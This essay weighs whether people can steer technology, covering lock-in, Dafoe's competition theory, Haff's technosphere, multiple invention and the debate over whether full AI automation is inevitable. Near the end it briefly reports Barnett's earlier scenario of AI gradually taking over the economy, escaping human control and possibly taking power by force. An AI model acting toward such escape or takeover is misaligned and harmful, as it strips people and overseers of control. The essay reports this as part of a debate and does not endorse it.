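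Arthur's model covers fewer cases than its fame suggests. It assumes that buyers can't wait, that they ignore what later buyers will do, and that no company owns either technology, so none can cut its price to win customers. Some technologies also don't have increasing returns. Engineers build dams in the best places first, so hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, and other sources of electricity can compete with it. And if the benefits of extra users eventually level off, both technologies may survive.

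### The keyboard and the reactor

Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Early typewriters had many layouts, often alphabetical, and their typing bars tended to jam. In 1873 Christopher Sholes found an arrangement that reduced the jamming, and Remington's sewing-machine factory made about a thousand typewriters with it. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and teachers taught it because employers used it. In 1932 inventors produced the Dvorak keyboard, which Arthur reports was supposed to be 35 per cent faster, but almost nobody switched to it.

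The economic historian Paul David made the case of the QWERTY keyboard famous in 1985. He argued that typists' skills and employers' machines had locked each other in, so that accidents of the 1870s and 1880s still determined how people typed a century later. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found poor evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster. Much of it came from a US Navy trial in the 1940s, in which August Dvorak, who owned the patent, seems to have been involved. A more careful test for the American government in 1956 found no good reason to retrain typists. If the Dvorak layout was hardly better, keeping QWERTY was not an expensive mistake.

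Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about the keyboard. Anyone can now change a computer's layout in its settings for free, whatever machine their employer bought, but very few people do, which suggests they expect to gain little from it. But the objection is about waste, and lock-in doesn't require waste. In the model, people can be locked in to the better technology as easily as to the worse one. QWERTY is therefore a reasonable example of a standard that is hard to displace, though not a good example of one that society should regret.

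Nuclear power is a more serious test, because a bad choice could have far greater consequences. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. In a 1990 study, the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water came to dominate because of an early lead, more than any proven superiority. In the 1950s, engineers were also developing reactors that used heavy water or gas and graphite, and nobody knew which type would produce the cheapest electricity. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, which needed a compact reactor. American companies used their experience from that work to build civilian power stations, and government support at home and in Europe extended their lead.

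The reactors fit Arthur's model in one important way, since the feature that gave light-water reactors their start was useful in a submarine and mattered much less on land. They don't fit it in other ways, because the model assumes many adopters and small decisive events, while a few governments and companies chose the reactors and spent enormous sums on them. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors, and Britain built gas-cooled ones into the 1980s, so a government willing to pay could use a different design. Nobody knows how well the alternatives would have worked with the same money and experience. Most claims about lock-in to an inferior technology have the same problem, because people stop improving the technology that loses.

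Arthur made a similar claim about steam cars, which he thought might have been preferable to petrol ones if engineers had developed them properly. However, the political scientist Allan Dafoe said in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people probably overstate path dependence, because some technologies were much more viable than others. The essay *No True Scotland*, by contrast, collects cases in which premodern societies developed surprisingly different technologies, and argues that more paths were open to them than we tend to assume.

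### How competition selects technologies

Dafoe had a different explanation for why societies find it hard to refuse a technology. In 2015 he tried to defend what was true in technological determinism, a label few scholars still accepted. He separated several claims that people had confused. Some writers mean that people pursue political aims through design, as when the builders of Paris's boulevards made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Others mean momentum, or the unintended consequences that Winner called drift. Dafoe was most interested in trends that appear over centuries regardless of what particular people were trying to do, such as the steady increase in the speed of transport.

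He notes that scholars who study technology close up usually find people making choices, while those who study it over centuries usually find patterns that nobody chose. He compares them to scientists studying water. Those who watch the wind and throw stones into a pond can explain the ripples. Someone who travels the world's coasts notices that the water rises and falls with the position of the moon. The people studying ripples would be wrong to dismiss this, but they could fairly ask how the moon moves the water.

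Dafoe answers the equivalent question about technology with military-economic adaptationism. Suppose a new technology gives its users an advantage in war or trade. Many groups may ignore it, but if one adopts it, that group grows richer or stronger. Its rivals must then adopt the technology too, or lose resources and perhaps their independence. After enough time, most of the surviving groups use it. Historians had argued that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". This can happen without any fighting, because leaders who expect to lose a war can adopt the technology beforehand.

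Farming may have spread this way. Dafoe mentions evidence that the typical person's health got worse after people took up farming. But farmland can feed many more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farmers could outnumber their neighbours and take their land. This could leave most people less healthy without anyone wanting that outcome.

Dafoe's main case is Japan, which Feenberg had also used as evidence for determinism. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gunmakers under central control and restricted what they made. Japanese weapons fell far behind European ones, though Dafoe goes too far in saying that the Japanese eventually forgot the technology, since villagers kept guns to drive animals off their crops. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and powerful cannon to demand trade, and said he would return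 for an answer. Within 15 years the shogun's government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

The new government wanted to keep Japan independent, and Dafoe's theory explains why that aim left it little choice about technology. Japan had been able to restrict firearms for two centuries partly because it was an island and hard to invade. It lost that freedom once other countries had ships that could bombard its coast.

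### How far does competition reach?

Dafoe thinks competition has a decisive effect only under certain conditions, the most important of which is scale. Competition needs time and groups to act on, so it can explain why nearly every large state has modern weapons, but not why a particular town chose trams. The technology also has to affect wealth or military strength, and rivals must be close or powerful enough to use their advantage. Military competition was a constant danger for most of history, but Dafoe accepts that it has declined a good deal in modern times. A country with secure borders can decide how to build its housing without considering whether its choice will expose it to invasion.

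Research on states supports part of the theory. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that governments do more to speed up the adoption of new technology when competition between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. Their evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption doesn't show that a country that held back would have lost its independence. Politicians and generals have often exaggerated such dangers to get money for things they already wanted.

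The theory can also become circular. If our only evidence that a technology was advantageous is that it spread, we can't use that advantage to explain why it spread. The case of Japan avoids this problem because, before the government decided anything, anyone could see what Perry's cannon would do to a wooden town. It is much harder to say in advance whether an office that adopts new software will outcompete one that doesn't.

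Competition also works differently from the lock-in that Arthur described. Farmers who switch to the less popular tractor lose the benefit of having many other users, whereas a country that gives up a weapon loses something only if its rivals keep theirs. If all of them gave it up together, none would be weaker relative to the others, but each would have a reason to cheat. The obstacle is therefore making and enforcing an agreement, which is harder for some technologies than for others.

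Even strong competition may determine less than it seems to. Dafoe cites an example from Hughes's history of electricity in Britain, where small local power stations suited the British attachment to local government. The First World War made their cost hard to bear, because munitions factories needed far more power than scattered stations could supply cheaply. In 1926 Parliament set up a national grid. War and industry had put heavy pressure on London's 65 separate suppliers, but that pressure did not determine who would replace them. Chicago had ended up with Insull's private monopoly, whereas Parliament, with a Conservative majority, gave the British grid to a public board.

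## Can groups steer what no individual can?

Parliament reorganised Britain's electricity supply in 1926, which no individual could have done. But in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014), the American geologist Peter Haff argued that people overestimate their control over systems of this size. He thought the world's technical systems had joined into a single one, the technosphere, which people keep running but do not direct. A group of Earth system scientists replied that Haff had overlooked what people can do through institutions.

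### People as parts of the technosphere

Haff's technosphere includes power grids, farms, banks, cities and governments, and everything in them, down to "office memos and humans". He describes its function as finding energy, mostly in fossil fuels, and using it to keep itself and its parts going. Before people had much technology, the Earth supported perhaps 10 million of them. Haff concludes that about 999 of every 1,000 people alive today owe their existence to the technosphere, so very few could leave it.

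He calls the technosphere autonomous, meaning that it tends to resist anything that interferes with its function, but he accepts that people can influence it. Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* gives the example of a power grid. When part of the grid fails, many people and automatic devices get it working again, "as if it were autonomous". But the repair crews work for companies that could decide to leave a line down, and Winner hoped that people would sometimes choose not to repair failing systems.

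Ellul and Winner had discussed autonomous technology in social and political terms, and Haff wanted to give the idea a physical basis. He began with coarse graining, which means describing a system at a chosen level of detail. A planner laying out a region's motorways needs to know the density of traffic but not where each car is, while timing traffic lights means considering individual cars but not their bolts. Haff then sorted the surroundings of any system by their size relative to it. Compared with a person, a blood cell is far smaller, a car is roughly the same size, and a city is far larger.

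### Haff's six rules

From these differences of scale, and from what any lasting system needs, Haff drew six rules:

1. Inaccessibility: a large system cannot directly affect its much smaller parts.
2. Impotence: most small parts cannot significantly affect the large system.
3. Control: a controller needs at least as many effective responses as there are disturbances to deal with.
4. Reciprocity: two systems can affect each other directly only if they are of similar size.
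5. Performance: most parts must do some work that keeps the system going.
6. Provision: the system must give most of its parts the conditions they need to survive and do that work.

Haff illustrates inaccessibility with a leaf. Anyone who tries to pick up one of its cells picks up the whole leaf. In the same way, the technosphere affects people only through things of their own size, such as salesmen, police officers and electricity bills. Haff thinks people therefore focus on the bill and hardly notice the system behind it.

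The rule of impotence explains why large organisations seem not to care about individuals. A tax office that changed its policy whenever someone complained would soon be unable to collect taxes. The rule has exceptions. A small failure can spread through a large system, as it did in 2003, when power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree and 50 million people lost electricity. Leaders can also have large effects, although Haff thought that most of them succeed by helping their organisations to survive. He counted Gandhi and Mandela among the few who changed a system by opposing it.

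Haff took the rule of control from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. If twenty different things can go wrong on a ship and the captain has an effective response to only fifteen, the captain can't be sure of keeping the ship on course. Naval engineers deal with this by making ships simple enough for one person to command. Nobody designed the technosphere, so nobody built in a position from which a person could control it.

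Performance and provision reinforce each other. People work and pay taxes, and in return they get food, medicine and the tools for their jobs. When smartphones spread, programmers began to earn a living writing apps, which gave other people more reasons to buy smartphones. Haff thought this growth might not last, because pollution or global warming might leave the technosphere unable to support the people it depends on.

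Haff admitted that his rules came from qualitative observation and were less exact than the laws of physics. Even if they are all true, most of them don't count against collective control. The rule of impotence holds in an election with ten million voters, since a single vote almost never changes the result, yet the voters together choose the government. The rule of reciprocity even suggests how a group could succeed where its members can't, since it implies that a national government and a national grid can affect each other directly because they are of similar size. Only the rule of control gives a reason to think a government would fail too, and whether it applies depends on how many problems the government can deal with.

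### What can institutions do?

Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, agreed with Haff that existing technology limits what people can do. For example, the owners of coal mines and oil wells want to recover their investments, which slows any change to renewable energy. But Donges and colleagues thought Haff took the point too far. He started from the difference in scale between one person and a worldwide system, and concluded that people have little influence even collectively.

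The term "macro-agency" refers to the ability of social structures, such as states, to direct and transform large technical systems. A bus driver can't close a coal-fired power station, but she can join a union, the union can pressure a political party, and the party can close the station if it wins power. Macro-agency comes from the actions of individuals and does not require a separate collective will. It still differs from one person's agency, because an institution's rules and past decisions constrain what it can do.

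Haff himself describes a chain like the one from the bus driver to the power station. A person can't move a transistor inside a computer by hand, but can with a microscope and a mechanical arm, because each link in the chain is close enough in size to the next. Haff allowed that leaders could influence large systems through similar chains. Donges and colleagues emphasize that these chains run throughout society.

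Their most basic objection is that people think about their relationship to technology and change what they do as a result. When Hörl and Haff discussed the autonomy of technology in an interview, Haff compared people to molecules that a wave carries along, but molecules can't learn about waves. If a water company forecasts that a reservoir will be empty by August, households may use less water and so prove the forecast wrong. Belief in a forecast can also make it come true, and people who are convinced that nobody can steer technology have little reason to try. But awareness isn't always enough. Officials in Beirut knew about the ammonium nitrate in their port before it exploded.

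Donges and colleagues saw "at best mixed evidence" that technology develops in complete independence of human intentions, and cited the ban on CFCs and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power. Haff never claimed that the independence was complete, so this objection damages his argument less than it seems to. Donges and colleagues also complained that if he were right, setting goals for sustainable development would be futile. That would be unwelcome, but it is no reason to think he is wrong.

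### Networks that change together

Donges and colleagues propose describing the world as an adaptive network instead of in Haff's layers. The network's points are people, organisations, machines and ecosystems, and its lines are the connections between them. What happens at a point can change its connections, and they in turn affect what happens there.

Coevolution is Donges and colleagues' term for a process in which technology changes what people do at some steps and people change the technology at others. For example, a few households in a street might put up solar panels. Their neighbours ask about the panels, and some buy their own. Local electricians get better at fitting them. The grid company now sells less electricity but has to strengthen its cables, so it raises its charges. Households without panels form a group to complain, and the regulator changes the tariff, which then affects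 whether people in the next street buy panels.

They wanted to build computer models of such networks on a global scale, with rules for how households, companies and governments make decisions. Researchers could then change the governments' rules and see how far the simulated energy system changed course. They hoped to find where people could change a system most effectively, and did not expect to predict a single future. In 2017 this was a research plan that would need an enormous amount of data, and it left open how much macro-agency people have.

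They also mention that projections from World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), have matched the actual growth in resource use and pollution remarkably well since the early 1970s. This match shows only that people did not change course during those decades, not whether they could have. It therefore doesn't establish Haff's view, although his supporters could argue that World3 didn't need a planner who chooses a course for the world because the world doesn't have one.

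### Ten towns and a lake

An institution has macro-agency only if its members can agree on an aim and hold one another to it. Even when they agree, they may fail to act. Economists study this problem using public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them.

Suppose ten towns empty their sewage into the same lake, and all ten councils want it clean. Treating one town's sewage costs that town 6 million euros a year. The cleaner water is worth 1 million a year to each of the ten towns, or 10 million altogether. If every town treats its sewage, each gains 10 million and spends 6 million, so it is 4 million better off than if none did. But consider the choice facing one town:

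| Other towns that treat their sewage | Its result if it treats (millions) | Its result if it doesn't (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 |

Each town saves 5 million by not treating its sewage, whatever the others do. All ten councils can work this out, so the lake stays dirty although everyone wants it clean. A promise may not help much. On Gilbert's account of joint commitment, the other towns would have a right to complain if one broke its promise, but the complaint would carry no penalty.

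Now suppose a regional authority imposes a fine of 6 million a year on any town that doesn't treat its sewage. Treatment becomes the cheaper choice by 1 million. Once all the towns treat their sewage, none pays the fine, and each has the 4 million it wanted from the start. The authority also has to catch offenders. If its inspectors detect only half of them, the expected cost of the fine is 3 million, which is less than a town saves by cheating, so the fine would have to exceed 10 million. Inspectors cost money too, and each town would prefer the others to pay for them, so the authority needs the power to collect taxes.

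The towns might manage without an authority if they agreed to stop treating their own sewage as soon as one of them cheated. A cheat would get 9 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, while an honest town would get 4 million every year, so by the third year the honest town would have earned more. But carrying out the threat would cost each of the nine honest towns 3 million a year, and a cheat might bet that they wouldn't do it. The towns could also sign a treaty that takes effect only if all ten join. This removes the advantage of staying out, because a town that refuses gets nothing instead of 9 million, but a town could still sign and then cheat.

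The towns gain control because they have an authority that can inspect, fine and tax them. The sewage works and the size of each town compared with the lake are the same with or without the authority, so a purely physical account of scale leaves out this difference.

### When there is no authority above the group

Countries that share an atmosphere are in a similar position to the towns, but no world government can fine them. Arias Maldonado (2019), in *Humanity as a political subject in the Anthropocene*, points out that the collective subject that is supposed to deal with global environmental problems does not exist. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise argues that humanity has no defined centre of authority and no explicit objectives. Countries can still put tariffs on goods from those that break an agreement, but each country that does so has to be willing to lose some trade.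 *Forms of Agency in the Earth System* concludes that people acting together have so far been better at causing global environmental changes than at reversing them.

Institutions also depend on the systems they are trying to change. The lake authority's laboratory needs electricity, and much of its tax revenue may come from the factories that pollute the lake. If the largest factory threatens to close, the authority may lower its fines. A government replacing its power stations has to keep most of them running because its hospitals and ministries need the electricity. It can replace the stations a few at a time, but this takes years, and a later government may stop the work.

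### Haff's answer

Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, replied to Donges and colleagues that physical limits determine which humanitarian goals people can achieve. His best argument returns to Ashby. The technosphere grew with only piecemeal planning and has kept working for years, although nobody understands its overall dynamics. Haff takes this as a sign that it can behave in more ways than any controllers know about or could regulate. Unlike the rule of impotence, this argument applies to governments as well as individuals.

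Haff's argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone could regulate the whole technosphere, but steering towards a particular aim takes much less. A thermostat can keep a room warm in winter without a model of the weather, because it can respond to the one disturbance that matters. Similarly, the lake authority needs a response to each way of polluting the lake, but can ignore everything else the towns do. Groups can also divide up the work. A government with separate agencies for food, medicines and aircraft can respond to far more problems than any one official could. Haff's argument about speed is more worrying. He warned that side effects, such as new pathogens and cyberweapons, might appear faster than people could respond, and Roden's argument succeeds only if they do.

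If a system changes course because a group has changed its aims, the group has steered it, even if its members are parts of the system, just as rowers can turn the boat they are sitting in. This would be true of a successful ban, even though Haff could describe the ban as something the technosphere did to itself, since he counts governments among its parts. In 2014 he suggested that shared stress from climate change might lead to "self-limiting" behaviour of this kind.

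Later writers have kept the idea of a technosphere but disagreed about in what sense it is autonomous. The historian of science Jürgen Renn, who wrote with Haff in 2019 about the technosphere and human wishes, accepts in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere* that technology is accelerating, that the technosphere organises itself and that most people can hardly influence it. But he denies that its future is settled. He had earlier suggested the name "ergosphere", from the Greek word for work, to emphasize that human labour made it and can change it. In this essay he keeps the word "technosphere" but replaces Haff's rules with six of his own. The last is that growing knowledge speeds up the technosphere's expansion but might also help people to control it. This fairly describes the history of science, but it leaves open which effect will be stronger. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability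 of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, adds that people are the only parts of the technosphere that can become aware of how it works, so only they can make it sustainable.

technosphere.blog's *Does the technosphere exist?* (2025) agrees with Haff that the technosphere is autonomous, but traces this to capitalism, which confined people in factories and managed them by strict accounting. If so, the autonomy results from some people's power over others, and scale alone does not explain it. A society could then hope to reduce it by changing who owns and manages industry. The Soviet Union is a warning that new owners may keep the old methods of management.

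Haff ended by proposing a short-run compromise in which people could support growth in total energy use, and the technosphere could in return supply more energy for uses such as medicine and removing carbon dioxide from the air. He thought that human well-being requires ever more energy, for health care and for protection against disasters, but that no system can increase its energy use forever. His claim about well-being is open to doubt, because Britain uses less energy than it did in 2005 and its people live longer, although part of the saving came from importing goods that British factories used to make.

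Nobody can sign such an agreement on the technosphere's behalf, so governments would have to use taxes, subsidies and permits to direct energy to hospitals and carbon capture. Haff's compromise therefore relies on the macro-agency he doubted. It would also face the same difficulty as the ten towns, because a country that left carbon capture to others would still benefit from the cooler climate.

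## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Haff and his critics looked at the same power stations and governments but disagreed about who was directing them. The history of a single technology rarely settles such a dispute, because each side can fit the story to its own view afterwards. To test the two views, we need to find where their predictions differ.

If people cannot steer technology, attempts to correct it should fail under any institutions. Companies would get around the rules, or a later government would have to repeal them, in Norway as much as in North Korea. If technology stays tied to human purposes, societies with the same technology but different institutions and values should get different results.

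Cars provide a rough test. Swedes and Americans drive similar models, but in recent years about 2 per 100,000 Swedes have died on the roads each year, compared with about 12 per 100,000 Americans. Americans drive further, which explains part of the gap, but they are also more than twice as likely to die per kilometre. In 1997 the Swedish parliament set a goal of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. Officials then put barriers down the middle of many main roads and replaced crossroads with roundabouts. The embedding view predicts such differences in death rates between countries with similar cars.

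A substantivist can reply that both countries still depend on cars, as the imaginary town did, so the two sides need to agree on what they are testing before they look at the results.

### Why the record is hard to read

Historians write mostly about technologies that succeeded. If a committee turned down a device in 1950, the only trace may be a memo in an archive. A survey of famous technologies will therefore make technology look harder to stop than it is. Missing records can also make technology look easier to stop than it is, because people who evade a ban try not to leave evidence.

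No one can disprove the claim that a restriction will fail "in the end", because there is always more time. China's rulers kept the methods of making silk from spreading west for centuries, until monks smuggled silkworm eggs to Constantinople in about 552. A determinist can count this as a failure, though a Chinese official who had protected the monopoly for thirty years and then retired would have called it a success. The steerability test avoids this problem by using a reasonable time limit, but people have to set that limit in advance.

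Determinists can also dismiss a success by saying that it served efficiency. Ellul did this when he attributed every effective state intervention to technique. To make their claim testable, they would have to say beforehand which technologies are too useful for any society to refuse, and then see whether a society refuses one of them.

Finally, a ruler's aims can be mistaken for those of a people. The silk monopoly enriched the emperors, and nobody asked the women who unwound the cocoons whether they wanted it. The monopoly is evidence that someone can control a technology, but not that a group can.

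### The list of 148

The ideal test would be to rerun history. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* says that a believer in inevitability should expect the same inventions, described in general terms, to appear in roughly the same order. Since nobody can rerun history, people look for cases that resemble repeated runs, in which several people invented the same thing without knowing about each other.

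In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* One was the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from histories of science and mechanical invention. Where historians disagreed, they followed the usual account, and they put question marks beside some of the doubtful names and dates. They also had to decide when two people had done the same thing. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 was so different from William Harvey's. But they kept the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail than Kant. Some of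 their cases are far from simultaneous, such as a theorem about hexagons that Pascal deduced in 1639, Colin Maclaurin in about 1720 and Friedrich Bessel in 1820.

Most of the entries are discoveries, not inventions. Only 13 are in the group for mechanical inventions, such as the sewing machine and the typewriter, although the telephone and the electric motor appear under electricity. The distinction matters because Neptune already existed, so two astronomers who calculated its position correctly had to get the same answer, whereas two engineers who want to help people cross a city might design different things, such as a tram and a bicycle.

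In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the American legal scholar Mark Lemley later used evidence of this kind to argue that separate teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. John Howells and Ron Katznelson objected on the patent-law website IPWatchdog (2011) that Lemley had relied on cases that were not inventions, such as oxygen and the theory of evolution. They also disputed his account of several inventions, including James Watt's steam engine.

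### Merton's bolder claim

By 1961 the American sociologist Robert Merton had collected about 260 cases of what he called "multiples", which he argued were the normal pattern in science. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he thought every discovery was in principle a multiple, even those that only one person had made. Some of his evidence came from unpublished work, including many discoveries by the English scientist Henry Cavendish that other people made again.

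Merton argued that when a discovery had only one discoverer, someone else would have made it but stopped on hearing the news. As evidence, he noted that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which they would have no reason to do if they had no rivals. His explanation is plausible but very hard to refute, because any discovery that seems to have had only one possible author can be counted as one that someone else would have made.

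Merton was more careful about inevitability than many of the people who cite him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton thought a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time, if a government decided that duplicate research was wasteful and paid only one team to work on each problem. So under his theory, governments have some influence over when a discovery is made.

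### Were they the same, and were they independent?

A list of multiples gets longer if its compilers are generous about what counts as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas named five discoverers of the conservation of energy. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn counted 12, and *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from 2026, counts 20 who each grasped "essential parts" of the idea. But Bowler and Morus (2020) point out that these people described their findings in different ways. Some doubted that energy was a real thing in nature, and scientists started calling the quantity "energy" only rather late. The fact that 20 people each found part of the idea is evidence that the subject was in fashion, but it is weaker evidence that any one of them would have found the whole idea.

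Independent discoverers may also have had the same teachers and books. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, but they came from the same British society and had both read Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations tend to outgrow their food. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether naturalists in a country without Malthus would have reached the same theory. Nautilus' *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* adds that both men depended on lucky opportunities during their travels, and that hindsight tends to make such luck look like destiny.

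### How common is independent invention?

A list of striking cases can't show how often something happens. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure how often researchers independently reach the same result. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 American scientists, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams had the same project. This happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. The rate was far lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, which is about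 0.02 per cent of the patents from roughly that period.

Clancy then calculates how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if a scientist abandons it. If someone else has a 3 per cent chance of publishing it in any year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent. But important problems attract more people. If the annual chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody publishes it for 20 years falls to about 12 per cent.

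For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the writer Brian Potter took about 190 important inventions from between 1800 and 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on the same thing. He found them in 105 cases, or 55 per cent. He counted people who had only described a workable idea, such as Julius Lilienfeld, who applied for a patent on a kind of transistor in 1926 but almost certainly couldn't have made one with the materials of the time. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, at least two efforts had succeeded or come close. Potter admits that many of his decisions about what counted as the same invention, or as independent work, were judgement calls.

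These results fit together fairly well. Somebody would probably have invented the light bulb without Thomas Edison, but most patented inventions might never have had a second inventor. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow in much the same place if history ran again, but whose branches and twigs would not. People who want to steer technology often care about the branches. Nobody in the 1950s could have kept nuclear physics secret for long, but Cowan's history suggests that the choice of light-water reactors might well have gone differently.

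### What separate societies share and lack

If technology follows a fixed course, societies that lose touch with each other should keep inventing the same things. The First World War is a small test. Enemy countries' journals arrived more than a year late, and scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. Clancy describes a study of scientific paper titles that found the two sides' research grew less alike in each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed some quite different specialities. When contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years.

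People in the Americas and the Old World were apart for far longer, more than 10,000 years. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) lists what the Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés found among the Aztecs in 1519. Like the Spanish, the Aztecs irrigated their fields, laid out streets in grids, wove cotton, paid taxes to officials and obeyed a king.

The similarities are real and need an explanation, but the Spanish had not worked all this out for themselves. They got zero and cotton from Asia through Arab scholars and traders. The comparison is therefore based on a small sample of two large regions, and people within each region had been copying their neighbours for thousands of years.

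The similarities also weaken as the description gets more exact. The Incas governed perhaps ten million people without writing and kept their accounts on knotted cords. They developed the same technology as the Spanish if we describe it as record-keeping, but not if we describe it as writing.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, adds the example of the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small figures but did not build carts, and porters carried goods on their backs. The usual explanation is that they had no animals strong enough to pull a cart. Drago replies that the Incas had llamas and still didn't use wheels. This reply is weak because the llamas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the people who made the wheeled figures. Drago makes a better point when he says that a porter with a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal. Europeans had carts for thousands of years and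 seem to have made little use of wheelbarrows until the Middle Ages, so even people with all the parts of a useful device can take a very long time to put them together.

### The case that AI's future is already written

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their essay argues that nobody really has a choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers people put in its way "only delay the inevitable".

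Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions form a "tech tree", a term from strategy games for a chart of which inventions must come before others. For example, nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. They conclude that this tree is "discovered, not forged", because people tend to invent things soon after they become possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 in 2022, and Barnett and colleagues estimate that there had been enough computing power to do so since about 2020.

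Google and Anthropic released models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 within about a year of its launch, which supports this account. But the engineers at these companies had read the same work, as Darwin and Wallace had. All three companies built their models on a design Google had published, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restricted some technologies, but they argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it, whereas nothing could replace nuclear weapons. They accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but say it would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage and has been possible for only about a generation. They also list controls that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad.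 The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. They conclude that no one can prevent a technology that offers a "quick, overwhelming" economic or military advantage.

This claim is much narrower than the one about the stream. Simultaneous invention also does little to support it, because the claim depends on the kind of competition Dafoe described. In the essay's example, a person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, while a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without employing any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues conclude that firms and countries that automate fully will outcompete the others. They may be right, but Hall and Héroult's independent invention of the same aluminium process is not evidence for that conclusion.

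### Drago's reply

Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to help individual people keep their place in the economy, so both sides have a commercial interest in this argument. He calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved.

His main objection is that the view can't be tested. If people develop a technology, its defenders say it offered a decisive advantage, and if people give it up, they say it didn't. This is a fair criticism of how the essay treats past cases, where the authors already knew the outcome. It is less fair to their prediction about AI, because they have said in advance that the advantage will be overwhelming. If several rich countries kept AI as an assistant to human workers for fifty years and stayed as rich as their rivals, the prediction would be wrong.

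Drago also argues that people can choose the order in which they develop technologies. For a long time, wind and solar power cost more than coal. Governments subsidised them because of climate change, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply, and they can now compete on price. Barnett and colleagues could say that this fits their theory, since they accept that people can give up a technology that has a good substitute. But solar power became a good substitute only because governments paid for it before it was one. If people can create substitutes on purpose, they can change which technologies are impossible to refuse.

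Drago also argues that nobody would need to recruit for something inevitable, as Mechanize's essay does when it ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This argument is weaker, because people who believe automation is inevitable may still want it sooner. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten it. They therefore accept that people can affect its timing, and a twenty-year delay could give a country time to change its tax system or retrain its teachers.

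### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who has written about how people could lose influence over their institutions, objects that the essay ignores the possibility of large groups getting better at acting together. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks a more "intentional civilization" could choose which technologies to develop.

Kulveit identifies a real gap in the argument. The claim that technology is beyond steering covers every institution people could have, while the historical cases show only what people failed to do with the institutions they had. Smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting machinery when no international body could inspect a factory. Similarly, the ten towns' dirty lake didn't show what would happen once an authority could fine them. But Kulveit offers no evidence that a civilisation of the kind he describes is likely to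 develop, and little for his claim that the trend is in that direction.

Kulveit's post also pointed to a comment Barnett had written two years earlier. In it, Barnett described AI gradually taking over the economy and then escaping human control, and called this bad. He suggested that people might use AI to foresee the danger and find ways to reduce it. Barnett replied to Kulveit that his views had changed less than Kulveit thought, and that he objected mainly to AI taking power by force. His reply clarifies his moral position, but it doesn't explain why foresight could have changed the outcome in the earlier account but not in the later one.

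Others in the discussion offered counterexamples, including China's silk monopoly and the fall in the number of nuclear weapons since the Cold War. One participant pointed out that even if a car is certain to stop, its passengers care whether the driver brakes or hits a wall.

### Arrival and use

Convergence is good evidence about whether an important technology will arrive. In 1935 Whittle let the patent on his jet engine lapse because the British Air Ministry would not pay the £5 renewal fee. If he had given up altogether, von Ohain's engine would still have flown in 1939. A country that decides not to develop a technology can't assume that nobody else will, and a group that wants to keep it from existing anywhere has to deal with everyone who might think of it.

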